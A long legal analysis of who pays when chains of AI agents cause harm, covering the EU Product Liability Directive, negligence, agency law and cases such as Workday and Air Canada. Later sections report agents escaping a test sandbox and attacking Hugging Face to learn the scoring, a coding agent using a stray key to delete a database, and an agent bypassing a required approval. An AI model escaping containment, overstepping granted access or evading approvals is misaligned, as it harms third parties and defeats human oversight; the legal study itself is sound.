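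The law firm Freshfields notes that a claimant can sue either the maker of an AI component or the manufacturer of the finished product. Marta could therefore try to sue the developer of the model inside B's agent. But under Article 11, a component maker escapes liability if the defect comes from the design of the product that contains the component. Marta's overdose came from message formats and limits that the providers chose, so the model developers could probably use this defence.

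The list has a gap for foreign software. If a physical product has no importer or representative in the EU, Article 8 makes the firm that stores and ships it liable. But if Marta subscribes to A's assistant on an overseas company's website, there may be no importer, and nobody stores or ships anything. A would still be liable, but she might have to pursue it in its home country.

### What makes an agent defective

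Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The test concerns safety, so an agent that is merely slow or unhelpful is not defective. The court considers what the public is entitled to expect, not what Marta herself expected.

The manufacturer's specification has no special status in this test. A provider cannot make a dangerous agent safe by writing a specification that permits the danger, and under recital 31 it cannot do so by adding warnings either. Marta therefore has a case even though A's, B's and C's agents all did what their makers intended.

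Article 7 requires a court to consider, among other circumstances, the product's ability to keep learning. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. B's agent might keep notes on past orders and, after hundreds in which the figure meant a single dose, start to read every figure that way. B could not defend itself by showing that nobody had programmed the agent to do this.

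Wagner explains that the new rules also soften the old approach of judging a product strictly as of the time of sale, because manufacturers now often keep control of a product afterwards. If B can still update its agent when Marta falls ill, the court can probably judge the agent by the safety standards of that day.

Even so, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that courts will have trouble deciding what counts as a defect in complex, adaptive systems. Language models make mistakes, and the directive sets no acceptable error rate. If B's agent misread one prescription in 100,000 and human pharmacists misread more, B would argue that its agent is safer than people are entitled to expect, and Marta would respond that this particular mistake was easy to prevent.

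### Whether A, B or C made a defective agent

The most useful part of Article 7 for agent chains covers connected products. A court must consider how a product can reasonably be foreseen to be affected by other products that people can be expected to use with it. Recital 32 gives the example of a smart home. A provider therefore cannot defend its agent by showing that it works perfectly on its own.

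This wording suits a claim against B. B's agent receives messages from many personal assistants, and B could foresee that some would state a dose without a time unit. An agent that guesses the unit when it could have asked arguably lacks the safety people expect of software that orders medicines.

C's agent also acted on a bad figure from another product. Marta has a further argument here, because under Article 7 courts must consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" has failed in that purpose. She would compare the dose check to a smoke alarm, the preamble's example of such a product. C would say the check exists to control the insurer's costs. How C presented the agent to its customers would matter, and a brochure promising to catch dangerous prescriptions would help Marta considerably.

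A claim against A is harder to make, because the provision on connected products concerns the effects of other products on the defendant's own, and here the danger passed from A's message to B's agent. But the list in Article 7 is not exhaustive, and it also includes reasonably foreseeable use, which for A's assistant would cover sending prescriptions to pharmacies. A would reply that many people write "10 mg" and that a pharmacy should ask if anything is unclear.

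All three agents could be defective. The directive has no category for a defective combination of independent products, so Marta must find a defect in at least one agent. She is fairly lucky, because each agent lacked a cheap safeguard. In another chain, every agent might cope with all the partners its provider could foresee, and the harm might come from a combination that nobody could have foreseen. No product would then be defective, and the victim would get nothing under the directive.

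### Built-in components and agents met at run time

Marta's position also depends on how A's agent came to work with B's. Under Article 8, a manufacturer is liable for a defective component as well as for the rest of its product if the component's connection to the product was within "the manufacturer's control". Under Article 4, this includes connections that the manufacturer makes, authorises or consents to.

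If A sells its assistant with B's pharmacy service as an advertised feature, B's agent is probably a component of A's product. Marta can then sue A for a defect in either agent without having to establish which was at fault. Recital 50 describes a similar case. A television manufacturer that presents a video app as part of the television is liable for the app's defects, even if the viewer has to download it from another company's website.

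The result changes if A's assistant finds B's agent through an open protocol while renewing the prescription. According to recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit others. On that reading, B's agent is an outside product, and A and B are each liable only for defects in their own agents. If Marta sues A alone and the court finds that only B's agent was defective, she loses.

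Her lawyer could contest this reading because control also exists where the manufacturer itself "performs" the connection. Here A's software, not a user, chose B's agent and connected to it, perhaps from A's own servers. A would object that this argument would make it responsible for every agent its assistant might contact. The directive's examples are mostly household devices and the services attached to them, so they give a court little help.

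Some providers may let their agents contact only partners from an approved list. Approving a partner looks more like authorising a connection than recommending a brand, so a provider may be liable for defects in the agents it vets. A provider that lets its agent contact any other agent may avoid that liability, which gives companies a perverse incentive not to vet.

### Getting evidence

Article 10 of the directive leaves the burden of proof with the claimant. Marta knows from the hospital that she took too much, but the messages that show why are on other people's computers.

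Article 9 helps her get them. Once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. Her doctor's prescription for 10 mg a day and a pharmacy label showing three doses should be enough to make the claim plausible. The court can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form and can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who may see a document.

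Article 9 binds only the defendant, which is a weakness when several agents form a chain. Recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If Marta sues only B, Article 9 does not give her A's or C's records. Nor does it give her the records of the pharmacy and the insurer, which she generally cannot sue under the directive. She therefore has a strong reason to sue all three providers at once, before she knows which of them is to blame.

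National laws will also differ. In a comparison updated in August 2026, Covington (2025) reports that Denmark's draft law would let courts order a defendant to compile new documents from existing information. Finland's would let courts dictate only how existing evidence is presented, and would not let them enforce those orders with fines.

### The presumptions of defect and causation

If disclosure is not enough, Marta can rely on the rebuttable presumptions in Article 10, under which the court treats a fact as proved unless the defendant disproves it.

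The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, or if the product does not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage in question. Under Recital 46, the second ground includes products that lack a legally required logging function. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use. Marta would struggle to use this last presumption because every agent worked as its maker intended.

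Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. She should meet this condition easily, because an overdose is the kind of harm one would expect from software that misreads doses.

Article 10(4) contains a broader presumption, which applies where, despite disclosure, the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect, the causal link or both, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. She must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as one source of complexity and states that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that her difficulties are excessive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties".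 Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

Marta's case may be too simple for Article 10(4) to apply. If all three providers disclose their records, the change from 10 mg a day to 30 can be traced through a few short messages, without anyone having to understand how a model works internally.

The presumption would be more useful where the records leave a gap, but Marta may be unable to use it there. Suppose exactly one of the three agents garbled the dose, the records do not show which, and each is equally suspect. The probability that any particular agent was at fault is then one in three. If a court takes "likely" to mean more likely than not, Marta cannot use the presumption against any of the three, although one of them certainly made the defective product. The directive does not define "likely", so a court could accept a lower probability, but under recital 48 the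 presumption should not amount to a reversal of the burden of proof.

### The main defences

A provider cannot use its terms of service to limit or exclude its liability to the victim, because Article 15 forbids such contracts. The pharmacy's failure to check the order does not reduce what B owes Marta, since under Article 13 a third party's conduct does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. But a court could cut Marta's compensation if she was herself at fault, for example if she noticed that her daily dose had tripled and took the tablets anyway.

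Manufacturers could traditionally defend a claim by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11(1) keeps this defence, but Article 11(2) excludes it where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4, the ability to supply updates is enough for control. B runs its agent in the cloud and can change it at any time, so proving that the agent was sound at launch would not help B. The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a company that could have repaired a dangerous agent and did not may have to pay for the resulting harm.

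The other important defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. The manufacturer must prove this, and what it knew itself is irrelevant. The defence would probably fail for A, B and C, because confusing a single dose with a daily dose is a familiar mistake.

The knowledge defence is more promising for harms that emerge only when many agents interact, which researchers are still discovering. But the relevant period includes any time the manufacturer still controls the product. Once somebody has published a description of a kind of failure, a provider that still updates its agent can hardly claim that the failure was undiscoverable.

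Member states may depart from this defence under the conditions in Article 18. Finland's draft leaves it out, according to Covington, while Germany, the Netherlands and seven other countries are keeping it, some with exceptions.

Marta has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the company liable. The last condition helps people harmed by a chain, who may need a long time to find out that provider B exists. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market.

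### When the new rules start, and where

As first published, the directive covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and the 1985 rules covered those placed before that date, so neither covered products placed on the market that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May by changing the directive's start to "after 8 December 2026".

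Which rules apply depends on when the product was put on the market, not when the accident happened. If B put its agent on the market in October 2026 and Marta takes the overdose in 2027, the 1985 rules appear to apply. However, Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new directive.

Product safety law may define when a modification is substantial. If it does not, Article 4 treats a modification as substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. Replacing the model inside an agent might qualify, but a routine repair would not. Recital 40 also includes changes that come from an AI system's continuous learning. If a provider updates an agent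 every few weeks, lawyers may argue over its version history.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

Germany has since joined the first group, which now includes at least four countries. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that it applies from 9 December. Austria had a draft, but according to Januschewsky the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, although it is outside the EU.

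### Objections from both sides

Liability under the new directive is more open-ended for a software company than for a kettle maker. It continues for as long as the company can update the product, and national law cannot cap it. The ten-year limit restarts after each substantial modification, so an agent that regularly receives major upgrades might never reach it.

The presumptions add to this exposure. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's progress report, calls them "claimant-friendly", and Covington expects them to contribute to a rise in claims. Januschewsky, who is about to release his own app, argues that the directive matters more than the AI Act to small businesses that build software.

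These worries are reasonable for companies whose agents handle medicines, vehicles or people's private files. They are less reasonable for companies whose agents only move money and documents between businesses, because Article 6 excludes most of the harm these agents can do.

That exclusion is a large part of what consumers have to complain about. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for a new AI liability law, after the Commission withdrew an earlier proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison is a little unfair to the directive, which will treat a defective agent that injures somebody much like a defective charger. But an agent is more likely than a charger to cause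 a purely financial loss, for example by sending €4,000 to a stranger.

Van Sparrentak also wants the law to cover the testing and development of AI. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, says several members of the Parliament have similar concerns. They believe the public and European businesses are not fully protected when a large company's experiments cause harm.

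In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As a company, Hugging Face has no claim under the directive. An individual who lost private files in such an attack would face a different obstacle, because Article 11 exempts a manufacturer from liability if it has neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

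The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied in the October debate that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. Her reply does not answer the complaint about compensation, because the Act gives victims no right to claim it.

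## When a company answers for what its agent did

The new Product Liability Directive does not let a company claim for damage an agent did to its systems, or let Marta claim for her lost €4,000. Both need another legal basis. They cannot sue the agent, because software has no legal personality and owns nothing, so they have to show that a company is responsible for what the agent did.

Lawyers mainly try four ways to hold a company responsible for what its agent did. They can argue that the company itself was negligent, treat the agent like an employee, apply the law on representatives, or treat the agent's words as the company's own statement. All four become harder to use once an instruction passes from one company's agent to another's.

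### The company's own negligence

In a negligence claim, Marta complains about something the company itself did or failed to do, such as releasing an agent without testing it. She must show that the company owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused a loss that the law compensates.

Strangers harmed by an agent may struggle to show that its provider owed them a duty of care. IMDA's group considered this problem in the hypothetical case of the agent that hacks a cloud service to get its user into a class. The group generally agreed that harm to the cloud company was foreseeable. But Singapore's courts also require "proximity", a close and direct enough relationship, and the agent's provider had no such relationship with the cloud company. Recognising a duty without one might mean that providers owe a duty to the whole world. One possible answer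 to this concern was that companies intend their software for use at scale and already have to keep patching it.

Marta has a stronger claim against B, whose agent exists to process patients' orders. But if she has lost only money, English courts would hesitate to hold B liable, because they seldom recognise a duty to protect strangers from pure economic loss.

The group judged reasonable care by what each company controlled. A model developer might have to disclose known weaknesses, for example, and a provider might have to test whether the agent obeyed its user. The supplier of the browser tool bore less responsibility, because its tool correctly carried out the clicks it received. Members proposed holding the user to the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user" and questioned whether such a person should have to watch an agent constantly.

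When a message passes from one company to another, negligence law still judges each company by its own conduct. B is not to blame for A's missing time unit, but it may be to blame for using an agent that guesses when a figure is ambiguous. The group also asked whether companies should guard their systems against other people's agents, for instance with a test that blocks software. It thought the answer might depend on whether the company knew about the agents or wanted them. For example, a pharmacy that invites orders from personal assistants would have trouble claiming that it didn't expect them.

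### Treating the agent like an employee

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongs even if the employer was not careless. This would help Marta because she would not have to show that the pharmacy made a mistake in choosing or supervising its software. She would have to show a relationship like employment and a wrongful act closely connected with it.

Vicarious liability makes one person pay for a wrong that another person committed, but software cannot commit a legal wrong. Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI* argues that the approach fails when there is no obvious human agent, because the candidates include the company that created the AI, the programmer and whoever wrote the prompt. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether a human pharmacist who did the same thing would have been careless, which would be a sensible test but also a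 new rule.

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) already applies the comparison with employees to consumer law. A business is responsible for an agent "in the same way" as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. A British pharmacy therefore cannot excuse its treatment of a customer by blaming provider B. But the guidance covers duties to consumers and does not settle how a court would decide an ordinary tort claim.

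Comparing agents to employees also gives little reason to hold one company liable for another's agent. Employers are not ordinarily liable for the wrongs of independent contractors, let alone those of the staff of a business they deal with. If the pharmacy's agent counts as its employee, A's assistant is more like a customer's secretary who phones in a badly worded order.

### Agency law and the Workday case

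Under agency law, a principal, meaning someone who has an agent act for them, is bound by what the agent does with the principal's authority, with authority the agent merely appears to have, or with the principal's later approval. But a legal agent has to be a person or a company, and American law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. IMDA's group briefly discussed whether a deployer could be said to authorise its AI agent's acts, then chose to focus on contract and tort.

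Agency law is more useful when the "agent" is the company that supplies the software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a supplier of hiring software, after he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its tools. He alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not the employer and did not make the hiring decisions.

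In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed the central part of the case to continue. It found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday, rejecting some candidates and advancing others, which could make Workday their agent under federal discrimination law. The court rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 it let the age claim proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

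The Workday case matters to other suppliers because the court distinguished software that applies a customer's criteria mechanically from software that takes over part of the customer's decision. If provider C wrote the rules by which its agent refuses prescriptions, C looks more like Workday than like a spreadsheet maker. But the court was interpreting discrimination statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, so Marta would need a law with similar wording to rely on the case.

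Agency law can hold a company responsible for work done further down a chain if each company delegated the work to the next. An agent with permission to delegate can appoint a subagent, whose acts then bind the original principal. For example, the pharmacy might delegate ordering to B, and B might delegate the checking of doses to a fourth company. A's assistant and the pharmacy's agent are in a different position, because they act for opposite sides of a transaction and the pharmacy delegated nothing to A.

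### When agents make a bad bargain

In the ending where A's agent and the insurer's agent settle on terms that Marta would never have accepted, it matters that the two agents are on opposite sides. She might try to escape the contract by arguing that it rested on a mistake the insurer knew about. But it is hard to say what the insurer knew if only its software took part.

Singapore's highest court faced a simpler version in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which IMDA's paper discusses. Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, failed to update its security credentials, so its system lost access to outside market prices. B2C2's trading program then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The majority asked what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the program. The programmer had not known of the mistake, so the trades were binding. The dissenting judge would have asked whether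 a reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have seen an obvious error.

B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always did the same thing in the same circumstances. The programmer of a language-model agent may never have considered the choice the agent makes, so the majority's test could let a company escape liability simply because its agent did something unexpected. The dissenting judge's test suits Marta better, because a reasonable insurer that read the six messages might well see that her assistant had misunderstood the co-payment. IMDA notes that this test makes business less certain, since nobody can rely on a deal until a court has decided what was reasonable.

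### The agent's words as the company's own statement

The simplest case is an agent that misinforms a customer. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards, but he had to apply before the flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot.

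A regional court in Kiel, Germany, took a similar view in February 2024. A business-information website's software had matched an official notice to the wrong company, so the site reported that the company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The court held the website's operator directly responsible, although no employee had written the entry. The notice came from elsewhere, but the operator had chosen to process and publish such notices automatically.

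For this route, a claimant has to show that the company presented the information as its own and that the information was wrong. A claim for compensation usually also requires that the claimant reasonably relied on it. Reliance can be hard to show in a chain, where the company's words may go only to other software. Suppose C's agent sends "approved" to the pharmacy's agent, which then tells Marta that her insurer has checked the dose. The pharmacy, not the insurer, made that statement to her, and the insurer would insist that "approved" meant only that it would pay.

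### Laws that stop companies from blaming the AI

In California, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI may not defend against any of these claims by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code).

The rule was largely a precaution, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant that had won with this argument. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, feared that it would also exclude useful evidence about an AI system. The California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis records that the Senate amended the bill in September 2025. The final text still allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

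Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail", but one of its supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, acknowledged that it did not make cases any easier for claimants to prove. The supporter's description seems better, especially for a chain. Provider B can no longer plead that its agent acted by itself, but it can still plead that A carelessly omitted the time unit, that the pharmacy should have checked, and that the insurer's limit was badly designed. A, the pharmacy and the insurer can likewise blame the others.

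The ban may have another loophole, because it seems to cover only AI that the defendant itself developed, modified or used. B did not develop or modify A's assistant, and it could argue that receiving a message from the assistant is not "using" it. On that reading, B could still blame A's agent, though perhaps not its own. Marta's lawyer would reply that B's agent used the message to order her tablets, and that the legislature is unlikely to have meant to let companies blame each other's AI.

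Andrew Ferguson, the head of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has also refused to treat agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*. But two years earlier, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, he opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that the agency had no power to punish a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool. The two positions are compatible, and together they suggest that he is more likely to act against a business that uses an agent than against the developer of the model inside it.

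Regulators in the UK have mostly relied on existing law. On 30 October 2026, the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom published the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which outlines how existing laws and regulations apply to personal AI agents. Earlier that month, an ICO director said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", according to Neely's *AI agents* (2026). The ICO had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests of agents but had not found any in breach.

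The regulators have begun to apply this to particular products. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK on 24 November, CMA (2026) reported that Meta had changed its terms to make them fairer after discussions with the CMA. Terms should contain no surprises about "where responsibility lies if something goes wrong". A technology company whose agent arranges loans or payments could also come under financial regulation, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026).

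These measures help Marta most in her dealings with A, because they concern a supplier's promises to its own customers. They do not determine whether A, B or the insurer must pay if the agents jointly misdirect her money. UK Finance (2025), which represents banks, called liability in chains of agents a key area of uncertainty and asked regulators, government and industry to clarify it together.

### An agent that the platform does not want

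Marta gave her assistant permission to act for her, but the companies it contacts may not have agreed to deal with it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent in Perplexity's Comet browser that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop. Amazon alleged that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary browser and ignored requests to stop.

Perplexity argued that the agent only did what the customer could do. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. The judge found that Amazon was likely to show that Comet had the users' permission but not Amazon's. This was not a final decision in the case, and the federal appeals court put the injunction on hold later that month.

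An earlier appeals decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supported the judge's reasoning. Power Ventures kept entering Facebook accounts with its users' consent after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held that the users' consent was no longer enough.

In an agent chain, a customer's instruction may therefore not protect the provider from a claim by the next company. If the pharmacy bars A's assistant and A sends it in anyway, Marta's consent is a weak defense. The reasoning also gives large platforms considerable power over which agents their customers may use. Amazon sells through its own shopping assistant, so it has a commercial interest as well as a security interest in keeping others out.

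Perplexity is at least a clear defendant, because it knew where its agent was going and that Amazon objected. The right defendant is less clear when an agent goes somewhere its company never intended.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most important real example happened in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. Agents that were supposed to be isolated escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which had taken no part in the test.

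METR, which independently evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*). About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

This harm involved multiple agents, but a single company, OpenAI, trained the models, ran the agents and designed the evaluation. Hugging Face therefore does not have to work out whom to sue, but it still needs a legal basis for a claim.

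Hacking law fits these cases badly. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires that somebody "intentionally" entered a computer without authorisation. Amazon can point to a business decision by Perplexity, but nobody at OpenAI may have made a comparable decision, and the agents' pursuit of a goal is not obviously the company's intention. According to IMDA's paper, when an agent follows its instructions, a court can look to the intention of the person who gave them, but when it departs from them, there may be no human intention behind the act. Zweifel-Keegan likewise suggests that criminal hacking laws may not reach as far as consumer protection law does.

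Negligence fits better because it depends on what OpenAI should have expected and prevented. California sued the company on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. No court has yet decided whether that is true.

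The state has a better case on foreseeability than the victims in Singapore's hypothetical. In the hypothetical, a personal assistant for daily errands hacked a cloud service, which was arguably an abnormal escalation. OpenAI, by contrast, was testing how well agents could attack computers, so an attack on the wrong computer was one of the most obvious risks. OpenAI could respond that it expected isolation to work and that coordination among hundreds of agents was new.

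AB 316 should stop OpenAI from pleading that its agents acted autonomously, at least in a claim by Hugging Face. It is less certain to apply in the state's suit, because the text refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the parties could dispute whether California itself was harmed.

### If the agents had belonged to several companies

If the 700 attacking agents had instead come from three companies, and a fourth had run the message board, Hugging Face's case would be much harder, even with the same agents and the same damage.

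Causation would be the hardest element to prove. A court usually asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If 200 of the 700 agents belonged to one company, the other 500 might have caused the same harm without them. Each of the three companies could make this argument, and all of them could be right. Courts have developed exceptions for cases where several causes were each enough to produce the harm, but Hugging Face would have to persuade the court that this was such a case.

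The companies would also dispute whose agent started the attack. An agent that wrote the first attack plan seems more important than one that joined at the end, although the last one may have done more damage. Hugging Face could not easily treat the companies as partners in a joint attack, because that normally requires an agreement or at least knowledge, and here only the agents had coordinated. An investigator would need interaction logs from all four companies to establish even the order of events.

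The fourth company might be the easiest to sue. If it knew that agents from many companies were exchanging messages on its board and chose not to monitor them, the complaint would be about that choice and would not depend on which agent did what.

A smaller incident shows that even a single agent can involve several companies. In April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Brinsa recounts how the agent ran into a problem with its credentials, found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the company's live database. A rental firm that lost bookings in such an incident could blame Anthropic for the model, Cursor for the agent, PocketOS for leaving the key where the agent could find it, or the cloud company for giving the key such broad permission to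 delete data. Each accusation is arguable, but the firm probably has a contract only with PocketOS.

### Harm that nobody could foresee

The PocketOS agent had found a way to act that its users did not expect. IMDA's group heard of a similar real case, in which an agent had fixed a bug and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval and released the fix. Members used the example to show that safeguards may not fully solve the problem.

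A company is not excused just because its agent's behavior surprised it, if the type of harm was foreseeable. IMDA's paper gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its deployer may not have foreseen theft, but it could foresee that a trading agent might lose people money, and that would be enough. This argument depends on how broadly the harm is described. "Financial loss" covers almost anything, far more than "loss through theft by software", and the paper concedes that the distinction can be fine.

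Some members went further, arguing that everyone in the industry knows agents behave unpredictably, so companies that release them could be taken to have foreseen and accepted that risk. Giving an agent more autonomy is also a choice. This argument is appealing, but it goes too far if it makes a company liable for every conceivable kind of damage. The group itself observed that foreseeability would remain a problem unless the risk could be narrowed to a defined type of harm.

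That leaves cases in which the type of harm was new and everybody took proper care. Under negligence law, the victim bears the loss. Members considered an analogy with *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of 1868 about a reservoir that burst and flooded a neighbour's mine. Its rule makes a landowner liable for the escape of something dangerous, even if the landowner was not careless. A few members thought an agent's unexpected behaviour was comparable to such an escape. Others were reluctant to call agents dangerous things.

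The group did not decide who should pay. It listed considerations for further study, including how clearly companies had disclosed the agent's weaknesses, who profited from the agent, whether there was insurance, and how reasonable it was to rely on the agent. Members recognised that emphasising disclosure has drawbacks as well as benefits. A warning that "agents may act unexpectedly" is true of every agent and gives a user almost no information, but if it were enough to avoid liability, each company could pass the risk down the chain to the consumer. The case against such disclaimers is even stronger for a third party like Hugging Face, which never had the chance to read one.

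### Adjusting negligence or examining the agent

The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch thinks courts can manage without a new theory. His *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI resembles traditional products more than most scholars admit, and that its complexity and opacity call for specific adjustments to tort law. He compares the problem of causation to medical malpractice. In some malpractice cases, a doctor's mistake may have reduced a patient's chance of recovery, but no one can say whether proper treatment would have worked. Courts have found ways to deal with that uncertainty.

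The comparison with medical cases works best when the claim is against a single company. A patient usually knows which hospital treated her and can ask for her file. In a chain of agents, it is often unclear which company made the mistake, and a rule that compensates for lost chances does not resolve that. Changing the rules of proof also cannot help the injured person when all the companies were careful, unless the court in effect stops requiring fault.

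*Operational Agency* (2026) starts from the agent's behaviour instead. It proposes that courts examine three observable features of the system: the goals it pursued, in place of intention; its capacity to predict results, in place of foresight; and its built-in safeguards, in place of care. A graph of the links between people, code and agents would then help a court trace blame to developers, deployers and users. The agent would not become a legal person or pay anything itself.

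This could be useful in the Hugging Face case, where the agents plainly pursued a goal and human intention is hard to find. But showing that the agents sought a result falls well short of showing that the company intended it, and courts, especially criminal courts, should be slow to infer one from the other. The evidence is also less reliable than it looks. IMDA's paper warns that the reasoning a model writes down may not accurately reflect how it reached its decision.

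The proposal helps Marta less, because no agent in her chain had a harmful goal, predicted an overdose or evaded a safeguard. Herbosch's more conventional approach suits her case better if she can prove what a careful company would have built, because it focuses directly on that question.

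## Proving fault, and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial losses, so unless a contract or the GDPR gives Marta a claim, she can recover her €4,000 only by proving that a company was careless. The rules for proving carelessness differ between European countries. In 2022 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, drafted an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It withdrew the draft in 2025, and part of the European Parliament now wants it back.

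### Proving fault under national law

Suppose the pharmacy bills Marta €4,000 for a course of treatment. B's agent sends A's agent two unlabelled account numbers, the pharmacy's and, for reference, that of a supplier that has since gone bankrupt. A's agent pays the money into the supplier's account. Both agents met their specifications, because B's did not require labels and A's did not require a check on the account holder's name. The money is now tied up in the supplier's bankruptcy, and Marta still owes the pharmacy.

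Under the general fault rules of most EU countries, a victim must prove a careless or intentional act, damage, and a causal link between the two. As the European Commission explained in its *AI Liability Directive* (2022), AI can stand between the careless act and the damage. The victim may find it impossible to prove that an input for which a company is responsible caused the output that did the harm.

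Marta may be able to get the message and the payment record. They show what A's agent received and did, but not why it chose the wrong number. It might have made the same choice even if B's agent had labelled both numbers. An expert who could test this might easily charge more than €4,000.

She also needs the applicable law to cover purely financial loss. The French Civil Code makes people liable for any damage they cause through their fault, which can include such loss. The main German provision protects life, health, freedom, property and similar rights, which normally don't cover money lost from an account. A German claimant usually has to show that the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like her, or harmed her on purpose. By default, the law of the country where the damage occurs applies, so the same two companies might have to compensate a French customer but not a German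 one.

The rules of proof also vary by country. A German judge must be convinced that a fact is true, whereas an English judge need only find it more likely than not. German courts have long required the manufacturer of a defective product to prove that it was not careless, but this helps people with injuries or damaged property more than people in Marta's position.

For a purely financial loss, the choice of country can decide the case. These differences may matter less to victims of discrimination by AI. Peter Craddock, a partner at the law firm Keller and Heckman, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the differences do not usually lead to very different outcomes for those victims.

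### Disclosure under the 2022 draft

The Commission's draft covered claims by companies as well as individuals, for any kind of damage that national law recognises. It left the definitions of fault, damage and causation to each country and changed only how claimants could prove their case.

Article 3 would have let a victim ask an AI system's provider or deployer (which the draft called the "user") for relevant records before suing. If the company refused, a court could order disclosure, provided the victim presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. Once she had sued, the court could also order the company to preserve evidence. The limits on such orders were much the same as in the Product Liability Directive.

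A defendant that disobeyed a court order for evidence would have faced a rebuttable presumption that it had breached the duty of care the evidence was meant to prove. Refusing the victim's first request, before any court order, would not have triggered the presumption.

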